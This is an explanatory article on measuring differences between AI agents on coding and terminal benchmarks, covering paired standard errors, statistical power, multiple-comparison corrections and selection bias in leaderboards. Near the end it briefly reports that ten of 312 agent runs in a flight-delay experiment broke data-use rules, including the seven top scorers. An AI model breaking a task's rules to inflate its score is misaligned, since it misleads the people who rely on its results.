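A p-value of 0.10 doesn't show that the agents are equally good, since the interval for B's lead extends to 6.6 points. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this mistake when it calls 23% of the pairs it compares "statistically equivalent". It compares all 325 pairs of 26 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and finds no significant difference in that 23%, including 24 of the 25 pairs with adjacent ranks. With 89 tasks, the comparison could easily miss a real gap of several points.

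McNemar's test also assumes that the tasks are independent. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on configuring software environments, uses a different test because its tasks fall into 14 related families. The test reverses the sign of all the paired differences in a family together, tries all 16,384 combinations of reversed families, and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this happened in only 24 combinations, which gives p = 0.0015. With only five families, the smallest possible p-value would be 2/32, or 6%, so no result could be significant at the 5% level. An analyst who prefers a standard error can put the paired differences into the clustered formula given earlier, as Miller recommends.

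Like the single-run standard error, the test treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population. If both agents gave the same results every time, B would be better on these 500 tasks by exactly 3 points, and the p-value would still be 0.10.

### Several attempts per task

With several attempts per task, the analyst subtracts A's pass rate from B's on each task. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these n differences divided by √n. *AgentRewind* (2026), a paper on helping agents recover from errors, averages the runs on each of its 82 tasks before pairing the results, which avoids the pooling mistake described earlier.

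The variance of the difference between the two scores is

[Var(p_B,i − p_A,i) + (run variance of A)/K_A + (run variance of B)/K_B] / n,

where K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per task. The first term is the task variance of the difference. It is small when the agents find the same tasks hard, and only this term benefits from pairing. The agents' luck is separate even on the same task, so their run variances add up, and only more attempts per task or more tasks can reduce that part of the error.

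McNemar's test doesn't apply when a task's result is a pass share such as 0.6. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests a paired t-test if the per-task differences between the agents are roughly normal, or a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two agents' labels within tasks. *UserSWE* used a permutation test and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, separated 17 of its 55 pairs of agents on its main score but only 5 on whether the agent resolved the task. Scoring only pass or fail can discard much of the information that distinguishes two agents.

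### Every pair of models on a benchmark

Each pair of agents has its own paired error, so a leaderboard with 150 agents has 11,175 of them. Sida Wang of Meta looked for a shortcut in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (December 2025, since revised). Wang calculated the paired error for every pair of models on each benchmark, using millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. The leaderboard data for SWE-bench Verified have one attempt per task. For MATH500, Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, enough to separate run noise from task noise. The plots omit pairs more than five standard errors apart, because it is already clear which of those models is better.

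When each model makes one attempt per task, the paired error turned out to be close to the single-run standard error of one model:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/n).

In the 500-task example, this rule predicts a paired error of 2.1 points, while the actual paired error is 1.8 and the unpaired error is 3.0. The rule amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) provides an independent check on 40 pairs of models from a leaderboard of question-answering tests. For the median pair, an unpaired analysis would need 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, which implies a correlation of about 0.53. But the ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, so the rule can be well off for a particular pair.

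Wang also found that run noise usually exceeds task noise in the difference between two models, and that it was about twice as large on MATH500. Averaging several attempts can therefore make a comparison much more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the error of a difference between two models that score about 50% is typically 6 points unpaired, 4 points paired, and 1 to 2 points with pairing and averaging.

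Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (saved version) of a coding model. With one attempt per task on SWE-bench Verified, the difference between the runs was 1.7 paired standard errors, below the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. Averaging each task's results over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

### A model that explains the rule

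Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which both agents have the same success probability on each task. These probabilities follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which has mean p and puts many tasks near 0 or 1. For p = 0.5, about 41% of tasks have a success probability below 10% or above 90%.

The variance of a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution is p(1 − p)/2. The total variance of one attempt is p(1 − p), so task variance and run variance each make up half of it, and the ICC is 0.5. When the analyst subtracts one agent's results from the other's, the task variance cancels because both agents have the same success probability on each task. The run variances add to 2 × p(1 − p)/2 = p(1 − p), which is the total variance of one attempt by a single agent.

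The distribution fits the measured success probabilities well, although Wang suggests treating the tasks that every model fails as a separate group with a probability of 0. The assumption that both agents have identical probabilities is less realistic. It implies that the difference contains no task noise, but on MATH500 task noise was about half as large as run noise. On CRUXEval at the lower temperature, task noise was larger than run noise, yet the total still followed the rule. Wang acknowledges that the rule needs more testing. For now, it is better to treat the rule as an empirical pattern than as a consequence of the model.

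Wang lists several exceptions:

- On multiple-choice tests where models score close to chance, their results are nearly independent, so the paired error is closer to the unpaired one.
- Two entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard from a system called SWE-Fixer don't fit the pattern, because they differ by a deterministic filter and not by a fresh attempt.
- Llama models in one set-up gave unusually repeatable answers, probably because of faulty settings, and had more task noise than other models.

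All the data come from tests of correctness, and the study doesn't correct for related tasks, such as those from the same repository.

### How task noise can dominate one score but not the difference

Most of the ICCs reported earlier were above 0.5, so task noise was the larger part of a single agent's error. Run noise can still be the larger part when two agents are compared, because pairing cancels the task difficulty they share.

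The *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* website shows both facts in the same data. Its February 2026 table covers comparisons between training runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| | Total error | Task noise | Run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 2.2 points | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Paired difference between two models | 1.9 points | 0.22 points | 1.9 points |

The run-noise column is calculated from the other two. Task noise accounts for about 67% of the variance of one model's score (an ICC of about 0.67), but only about 1% of the variance of the difference between the two models. With five attempts per task, the standard error of the difference would therefore fall from 1.9 points to about 0.9, while that of a single model's score would fall only from 2.2 to 1.9.

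These models came from closely related training runs, so they found almost exactly the same tasks hard. Unrelated agents agree less. Let r be the correlation between two agents' success probabilities across tasks. If the agents have equal success rates and equal ICCs, the correlation between their single results is ICC × r, and

paired standard error = single-run standard error × √(2(1 − ICC × r)).

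The table applies this to two agents that score about 40% on 500 tasks, where the unpaired error is 3.1 points.

| ICC | r | Task noise in the difference | Run noise in the difference | Paired error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 points | 1.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 points | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2.6 points | 1.7 points | 3.1 points |
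| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 points | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |

The first row is the Beta model. In general, run noise is the larger part of the error whenever r is above 2 − 1/ICC. For agents with an ICC of 0.75, that threshold is two thirds.

The SWE-bench leaderboard has only one attempt per task, so it can't show how often r is that high for agents from different developers. If such agents have an ICC of 0.67 and follow Wang's rule, r is about 0.75 and run noise is somewhat larger than task noise. At an ICC of 0.75, the two would be equal.

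The LessWrong post on Terminal-Bench attributes the many unresolved comparisons to the small number of tasks rather than to inconsistent agents, because the agents' ICCs were between 0.5 and 0.8. But an ICC describes one agent's score, so it can't show whether tasks or runs add more noise to the difference between two agents. The conclusion may still be right, because every agent made at least five attempts per task, and averaging those attempts had already removed most of the run noise.

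### When pairing helps little

Pairing reduces the standard error only slightly if the agents find different tasks hard or if most of the variation is luck, as in the last two rows of the table. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a paper on how errors spread through chains of language models, has a real example. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 each had a chance to catch the same 346 errors. Both caught 212, only Gemini caught 39, only DeepSeek caught 50 and both missed 45. The correlation between their results is 0.33, and pairing reduces the standard error of the 3.2-point gap only from 3.3 points to 2.7. If the correlation is negative, as it might be for two agents with opposite specialities, the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the correct one to use.

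The agents also need to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, because the paired standard error doesn't show a difference in computing resources like the one Anthropic tested. *UserSWE* fixes the simulated user's sequence of personas for each task before any agent starts, so every agent faces the same sequence.

A shift shared by the tasks in only one agent's run doesn't cancel either. If each run in the 500-task example had its own shift with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true standard error of the difference would be 2.8 points instead of 1.8. Alternating the two agents' attempts on the same machines during the same hours would make some of these shifts affect both agents and cancel.

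In further simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that the paired standard error, like the single-run one, gives intervals that are too narrow on small benchmarks. They recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the agents.

### When only the scores are public

Two published scores don't determine the paired error. If agents A and B score 65% and 68% on the same 500 tasks, it could be anything from 0.8 points, if B passes every task that A passes, to 3.7 points, if the sets of tasks they pass overlap as little as possible. The unpaired error of 3.0 points is the safer choice, because agents' results on the same tasks are nearly always positively correlated. When they are, a gap that is significant by the unpaired error is also significant by the paired one. Wang's rule gives 2.1 points, which is a better guess when each agent attempts each task once.

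*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 coding tasks with three attempts each, uses the models' overall pass rates to calculate two unpaired limits for the gap between each pair of models. The optimistic limit assumes that all tasks are equally hard for a model, and the conservative one assumes that a model always passes or always fails a given task. The gap exceeds even the conservative limit in 78 of the 171 pairs. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Fable 5.1 by 20.0 points, and the conservative limit is 17.3.

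The 4.5-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 is below even the optimistic limit of 7.2 points. The difference could still be significant, because a paired interval could be narrower than either limit, as *sudo L7* notes. Checking this would require the results for each task. Developers who don't want to release those can still follow Miller's advice and publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation for each comparison.

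## How large a difference must be before it means something

Suppose two closely related agents score 40% and 42% on the same 500 tasks, with one run each. The paired standard error of that 2-point gap is about 1.9 points. Two equally good agents would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 29% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the second agent is better or that the two are equally good. To interpret it, we need to know how large a gap this comparison could have detected.

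### False positives and missed differences

At the 5% level, a difference is statistically significant if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.7 points here. If the agents are equally good, the test gives a false positive 5% of the time. It can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size.

If the second agent is truly 2 points better, the observed gap varies around 2 points with a standard error of 1.9, and it passes the threshold only about 19% of the time. A true difference of 3.7 points would give a power of 50%, because half the observed gaps would fall short of it. To reach the customary 80%, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Therefore

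minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error.

In the example, the smallest true difference the test would reliably detect is 5.3 points. An observed gap can be smaller than that and still be significant, as a gap of 4 points would be, even though the test would often miss a true difference of that size.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. If the true difference is 2 points, any significant gap in the right direction must be at least 3.7 points, so it overstates the improvement by at least 1.7 points.

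Miller gives a version of the formula for planning a comparison:

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n).

Here ω² is the task variance of the paired difference, σ_A² and σ_B² are the two agents' run variances, and K_A and K_B are their attempts per task. Solving for n gives the number of tasks needed to detect a chosen difference.

In Miller's example, two models answer 198 questions, each has a run variance of 1/6, and ω² is 1/9. Raising the attempts per question from one to ten cuts the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The 1/9 comes from the arithmetic error described earlier, and the correct value of 1/12 gives 12.9 and 6.8 points instead. With unlimited attempts, the minimum would be 5.7 points.

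Miller also calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. That calculation uses the same 1/9 and assumes no run noise. With 1/12, the number falls to 727. If we keep 1/12 but each model makes a single pass-or-fail attempt at each question, with the run variance of 1/6 from the other example, the number rises to about 3,600.

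The variances have to come from earlier data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends running a pilot with the planned model, prompts and kind of task, and adding some margin because the pilot's estimates are uncertain.

### What 89 and 500 tasks can resolve

The table applies the formula to benchmarks the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Verified. It assumes that:

- both agents score about 40% and have an ICC of 0.7, so the run variance is 0.072
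- their success probabilities have a correlation across tasks of 0.9 if the agents are closely related and 0.5 if they are not
- tasks are independent, and no shared shift affects either agent
- the test is two-sided at the 5% level, with 80% power, and compares only these two agents.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | New tasks, closely related agents | New tasks, less related agents | These tasks only |
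|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 1 | 12.5 points | 16.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 89 | 5 | 7.4 points | 13.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 89 | Unlimited | 5.4 points | 12.2 points | 0 |
| 500 | 1 | 5.3 points | 7.0 points | 4.8 points |
| 500 | 5 | 3.1 points | 5.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 500 | Unlimited | 2.3 points | 5.1 points | 0 |

A 500-task benchmark can't reliably detect a 2-point difference that holds for new tasks, however many attempts the agents make at each task. Detecting one would take at least 660 tasks with unlimited attempts if the agents are closely related, and about 3,300 if they are less related.

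If the agents score about 80% instead of 40%, the detectable differences are 18% smaller, or about 6 to 11 points with five attempts at each of 89 tasks. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, where every entry has five attempts per task, the top six scores in summer 2026 ranged from 78.4% to 83.8%, a difference of 5.4 points. The leaderboard lists the top score as 83.8% ± 1.2%. That margin is smaller than even the pooled standard error of 1.7 points, so it can account only for run noise.

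Extra tasks help only if the agents can differ on them. A task that both agents always pass adds nothing to the gap in the number of passes. If half of a benchmark's tasks are of this kind, removing them roughly doubles both the gap in percentage points and its standard error, so a significance test gives almost the same result. Terminal-Bench dropped two such tasks in version 4.0 after all the latest models had solved them five times out of five. Dropping them makes evaluations cheaper but no better at separating those models.

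### Nine runs for 2 points, 36 for 1

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each agent it takes to detect an improvement on SWE-bench Verified, testing at the 5% level with 80% power. They used the smallest, median and largest standard deviations between runs that they had measured.

| True improvement | Spread of 0.7 points | Spread of 1.5 points | Spread of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
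| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

These numbers are easy to derive. If single runs have a standard deviation σ, the average of K runs has a variance of σ²/K. The difference between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/K, so its standard error is σ√(2/K). Setting the true difference Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for K gives

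K = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ².

For σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, this is 8.8, which rounds up to nine runs of each agent. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the number of runs to 36 for each agent. At the stricter 1% significance level, a 2-point difference takes 14 runs of each agent.

The formula treats σ as known. A team that estimates it from the same runs has to use a t-test, which needs about one more run per agent. The formula also assumes that scores are roughly normal. Bjarnason and colleagues checked this for their twelve combinations and found a significant departure from normality in one, though ten runs are too few to reveal a mild departure.

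The main limit is that σ contains no task noise. Nine runs of each agent can support the claim that one is better on these 500 tasks, but the claim that it is better at fixing bugs in general requires further calculation. With σ = 1.5, nine runs each give the difference a standard error of 0.7 points. For two closely related agents, task noise contributes a standard error of 0.8 points, which raises the combined standard error for new tasks to 1.1 points and lowers the power to detect a 2-point difference from 80% to about 45%.

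Sometimes the limit hardly matters. In the comparison of training runs described earlier, task noise added only 0.22 points, so nine runs would still have a power of about 77% for new tasks. A team that makes a small change to its own agent may also have little task noise, but it would need to check this with task-level results. Two agents from different developers are unlikely to be that similar.

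### When there is only one task

A team that wants an agent for one particular job can't average out luck over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, whose flight-delay experiment appeared earlier, studied this case with 584 runs in September 2026. Their score, the chance that the delivered program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, is continuous. They choose the number of runs with 16σ²/Δ², which is the formula above with a rounded constant.

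Detecting the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst of the six pairings of a harness and a model would take about 20 runs of each pairing. Detecting the widest gap between two harnesses on the same model, 0.0053, would take about 66 runs of each harness. Both gaps were chosen after seeing the data, which makes them look larger and easier to detect than gaps chosen in advance.

As mentioned earlier, three-run averages put the weaker of two pairings ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Even a difference that is clear on average can be a poor guide to the next run. In another comparison, a larger model beat a smaller one from the same family by 0.0091. With about 150 usable runs of each, this gap was 7.1 standard errors from zero, yet a single run of each would still favour the smaller model 28% of the time.

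The study covers one task, so its run counts don't apply to benchmarks with many tasks. Even on this task, the differences shrank when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on flights from a later year. The larger model's lead fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027.

### Neighbours on a leaderboard

Adjacent entries on a leaderboard are usually the hardest to tell apart. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, the LessWrong post discussed earlier, could not separate 24 of the 25 adjacent pairs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 23% of all 325 pairs. It resampled whole tasks, weighted each task equally and corrected for the number of comparisons. The entries ranked 5 to 13 were within 5 points of each other.

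The 24 out of 25 mostly reflects how crowded the leaderboard is. The table's smallest detectable difference for new tasks with five attempts is 7.4 points, so 26 agents would have to span 185 points on a 100-point scale for every adjacent pair to be reliably separable. The other figure, the 77% of pairs that the benchmark does separate, is a fairer measure of it.

The remaining 23% are unresolved, which doesn't make them equivalent. To show that two agents are equivalent, an analyst has to choose a margin too small to matter, say 2 points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within 2 points of zero. For a 95% interval, the standard error has to be about 1 point or less. With five attempts on 89 tasks, it is at least 2.6 points under the table's assumptions, so even identical scores would not show that two agents are equivalent.

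The post also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22 points higher in one harness than in another, and that Claude Opus 4.5's scores spanned 15 points across four harnesses. Gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro's scores spanned only 4 points across four harnesses, about what chance would produce if the harnesses were equally good. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, also reports gaps between harnesses on this benchmark that are much larger than most entries' published standard errors.

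The post concludes that developers should spend their time choosing a harness rather than between the top two models. The evidence for that is weaker, because the post compares the widest gap between harnesses with the gap between neighbouring models. A fair comparison would also need the widest gap between models in the same harness, but the post notes that its data have only one model per harness.

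In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu compared the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026 and found no significant difference in any of the 45 pairs. The top ten scores spanned 3.6 percentage points, down from 19.2 in September 2024. The test had 80% power to detect a difference of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between neighbours in the ranking was 1.4. They also found no significant difference between any two of the top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) used five runs on each programming problem and could not distinguish 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs.

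Better grading can sometimes separate agents that more runs would not. When Dong, Zhan and Hu used stricter tests on SWE-bench Verified, 17.7% of the median agent's previously passing solutions failed. Among the top 30 agents, the group that their analysis could not separate from the leader shrank from 23 to five.

### Many comparisons at once

Each test at the 5% level has its own chance of a false positive. If ten agents are equally good and someone tests all 45 pairs, on average two or three pairs will look different, and the chance of at least one false positive is over 60%.

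Holm's correction keeps the chance of one or more false positives across all the comparisons at 5% or less. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. With 45 pairs, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0011, which takes a gap of about 3.3 standard errors instead of the 1.96 needed for a single comparison.

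Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the results considerably. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark of story continuation, compared 32 system configurations. Of the 31 adjacent pairs, 17 differed significantly before Holm's correction and 8 after. The paper does not group the rest into tied tiers, which is sensible because system A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly better than C.

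The LessWrong post used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is less strict than Holm's. It limits the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant to 5%, so about a dozen of the post's roughly 250 significant pairs could be false. That is acceptable for an overview of a leaderboard. Someone who wants to announce one winner should use Holm's correction, and someone who planned a single comparison in advance needs neither correction.

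### The best of ten equal variants

Developers often try several prompts or harness settings and report the best score. Suppose ten variants are equally good and their scores have a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of ten independent normal values is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will typically look 2.3 points better than it is. With 20 variants, the overestimate is 2.8 points.

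If the variants really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ_w × κ,

where h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences, σ_w is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and κ is 1.54 for ten variants. Suppose the true scores also have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Then h² is 0.5 and σ_w is 2.1. The winner looks 3.3 points better than average, and half of that is real. Choosing the best variant was still a good idea, but its score is 1.6 points too high.

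Accepting every change that seems to help causes the same problem, even when candidates are tested one at a time. If a change lowers the true score by 2 points and the comparison has a standard error of 2 points, the change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the apparent gain averages about 1 point.

The remedy is to run the winner again and ignore the runs that selected it. New runs on the same tasks remove the effect of lucky decoding, but only new tasks can show whether the variant just suits the original ones. In Nguyen's experiments with small coding agents, three modified agents led their initial tests. On new tasks, their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points. The +4.10-point gain failed a statistical test that allowed for differences between repositories, and Nguyen does not call it an improvement.

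Public leaderboards select winners too. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much this inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 entries shared the lead at 79.2%. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of the tasks, found the winner on that sample and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on the full benchmark. Rescaled to 500 tasks, the average excess was 0.9 points, which puts the leaders at about 78.3%. To check the method, they selected winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

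The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. A rise of less than a point is well within the paired error. The seven rises weren't necessarily pure luck, though, because each previous record was also a selected score, so part of the inflation from selection cancels in the comparison.

Nobody outside a company can correct for versions that it tested but never published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this problem on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. Some developers tested several versions there privately and released only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points on a scale where the average was 1,200.

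Choosing the runs with the highest scores can also favor cheating. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven that scored highest. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore recommend rejecting runs that break the rules before ranking the rest.

### Is more evidence worth the cost?

An entry on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard cost between $134 and $2,059 for five attempts at each of 89 tasks, or $0.30 to $4.63 per attempt. At those prices, running two agents nine times each on 500 tasks would cost about $2,700 to $42,000. Detecting a 1-point difference would cost four times as much. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that the expense is an obstacle for academic groups, but argue that poorly informed decisions cost more in the long run.

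How large a difference must be depends on the decision. A 5% test protects against announcing improvements that aren't real, which suits a paper or a press release. A team that has to pick one of two agents today, at the same price and with no cost of switching, should take the one with the higher score. With the 2-point gap from the start of this section, the leading agent would have about an 86% chance of being better on new tasks, if the team had no prior reason to expect a large or small difference.

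Most small changes do little, however. If the true differences between a team's variants have a standard deviation of 1 point, the chance that the leading variant is better falls to 69% and the expected gain to 0.4 points. That is still a reason to prefer the leading variant if both are equally easy to adopt, but it doesn't justify a month of rebuilding a product around it.

Cost can also decide a choice that the scores leave open. Dong, Zhan and Hu found that six statistically tied agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed more than sevenfold in median tokens per run. In the flight-delay experiment, the larger model cost about fifteen times as much as the smaller one for its gain of 0.0091.

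A team that needs one good result rather than a ranking can often make better use of extra attempts by keeping the best one. In the same experiment, keeping the best valid program from three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the larger model did, for roughly $2 in total. This works when the team can score the results reliably.

For a team checking whether an update broke something, missing a real drop may be worse than a false alarm, so the team can reasonably investigate a 2-point drop even when it is far from statistically significant.

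### What to do about a 2-point gap

1. Decide whether the claim is about these tasks or about new ones, and whether 2 points would change any decision. If they wouldn't, stop here.
2. Check that both agents had the same tasks, graders, time limits and computing resources. Memory and processor limits alone have moved a score by 6 points.
3. Calculate the paired standard error from the task-level results. If only the scores are public, √(p(1 − p)/n) is a reasonable guess for single runs. On 500 tasks, a 2-point gap will usually be about one standard error, which is a reason to look further rather than a finding.
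4. Ask how many variants the developer tried. If one of the agents was the best of several, run it and its rival again and leave out the earlier runs.
5. For a claim about these tasks, set the number of runs in advance, using the measured spread. With a spread of 1.5 points, that means at least nine runs each. Alternate the agents over several days and test once at the end. Testing after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.
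6. For a claim about new tasks, check whether the benchmark has enough of them. If it doesn't, add tasks or report the difference as unresolved.
7. If the choice can't wait, weigh the likely gain against the costs of running and switching, and don't describe the chosen agent as proven better.

Published results rarely contain enough information to follow these steps. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen agents on 107 planning and scheduling tasks, with only a single run for thirteen of the agents. It reports a best pass rate of 35.51%, or 38 of 107 tasks. The two decimals overstate the precision, because the 95% Wilson interval runs from 27% to 45%.

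A good report of a comparison needs only a few lines. Here is an invented example, with standard errors from the same assumptions as the table:

> Agent B passed 42.0% of attempts and agent A passed 40.0%. Each agent attempted the same 500 tasks five times, in the same harness and with the same resource limits, in alternating runs over five days. The difference was 2.0 points, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points for these tasks and −0.2 to 4.2 points for new tasks of the same kind. This was the only comparison made, and the number of runs was fixed in advance.
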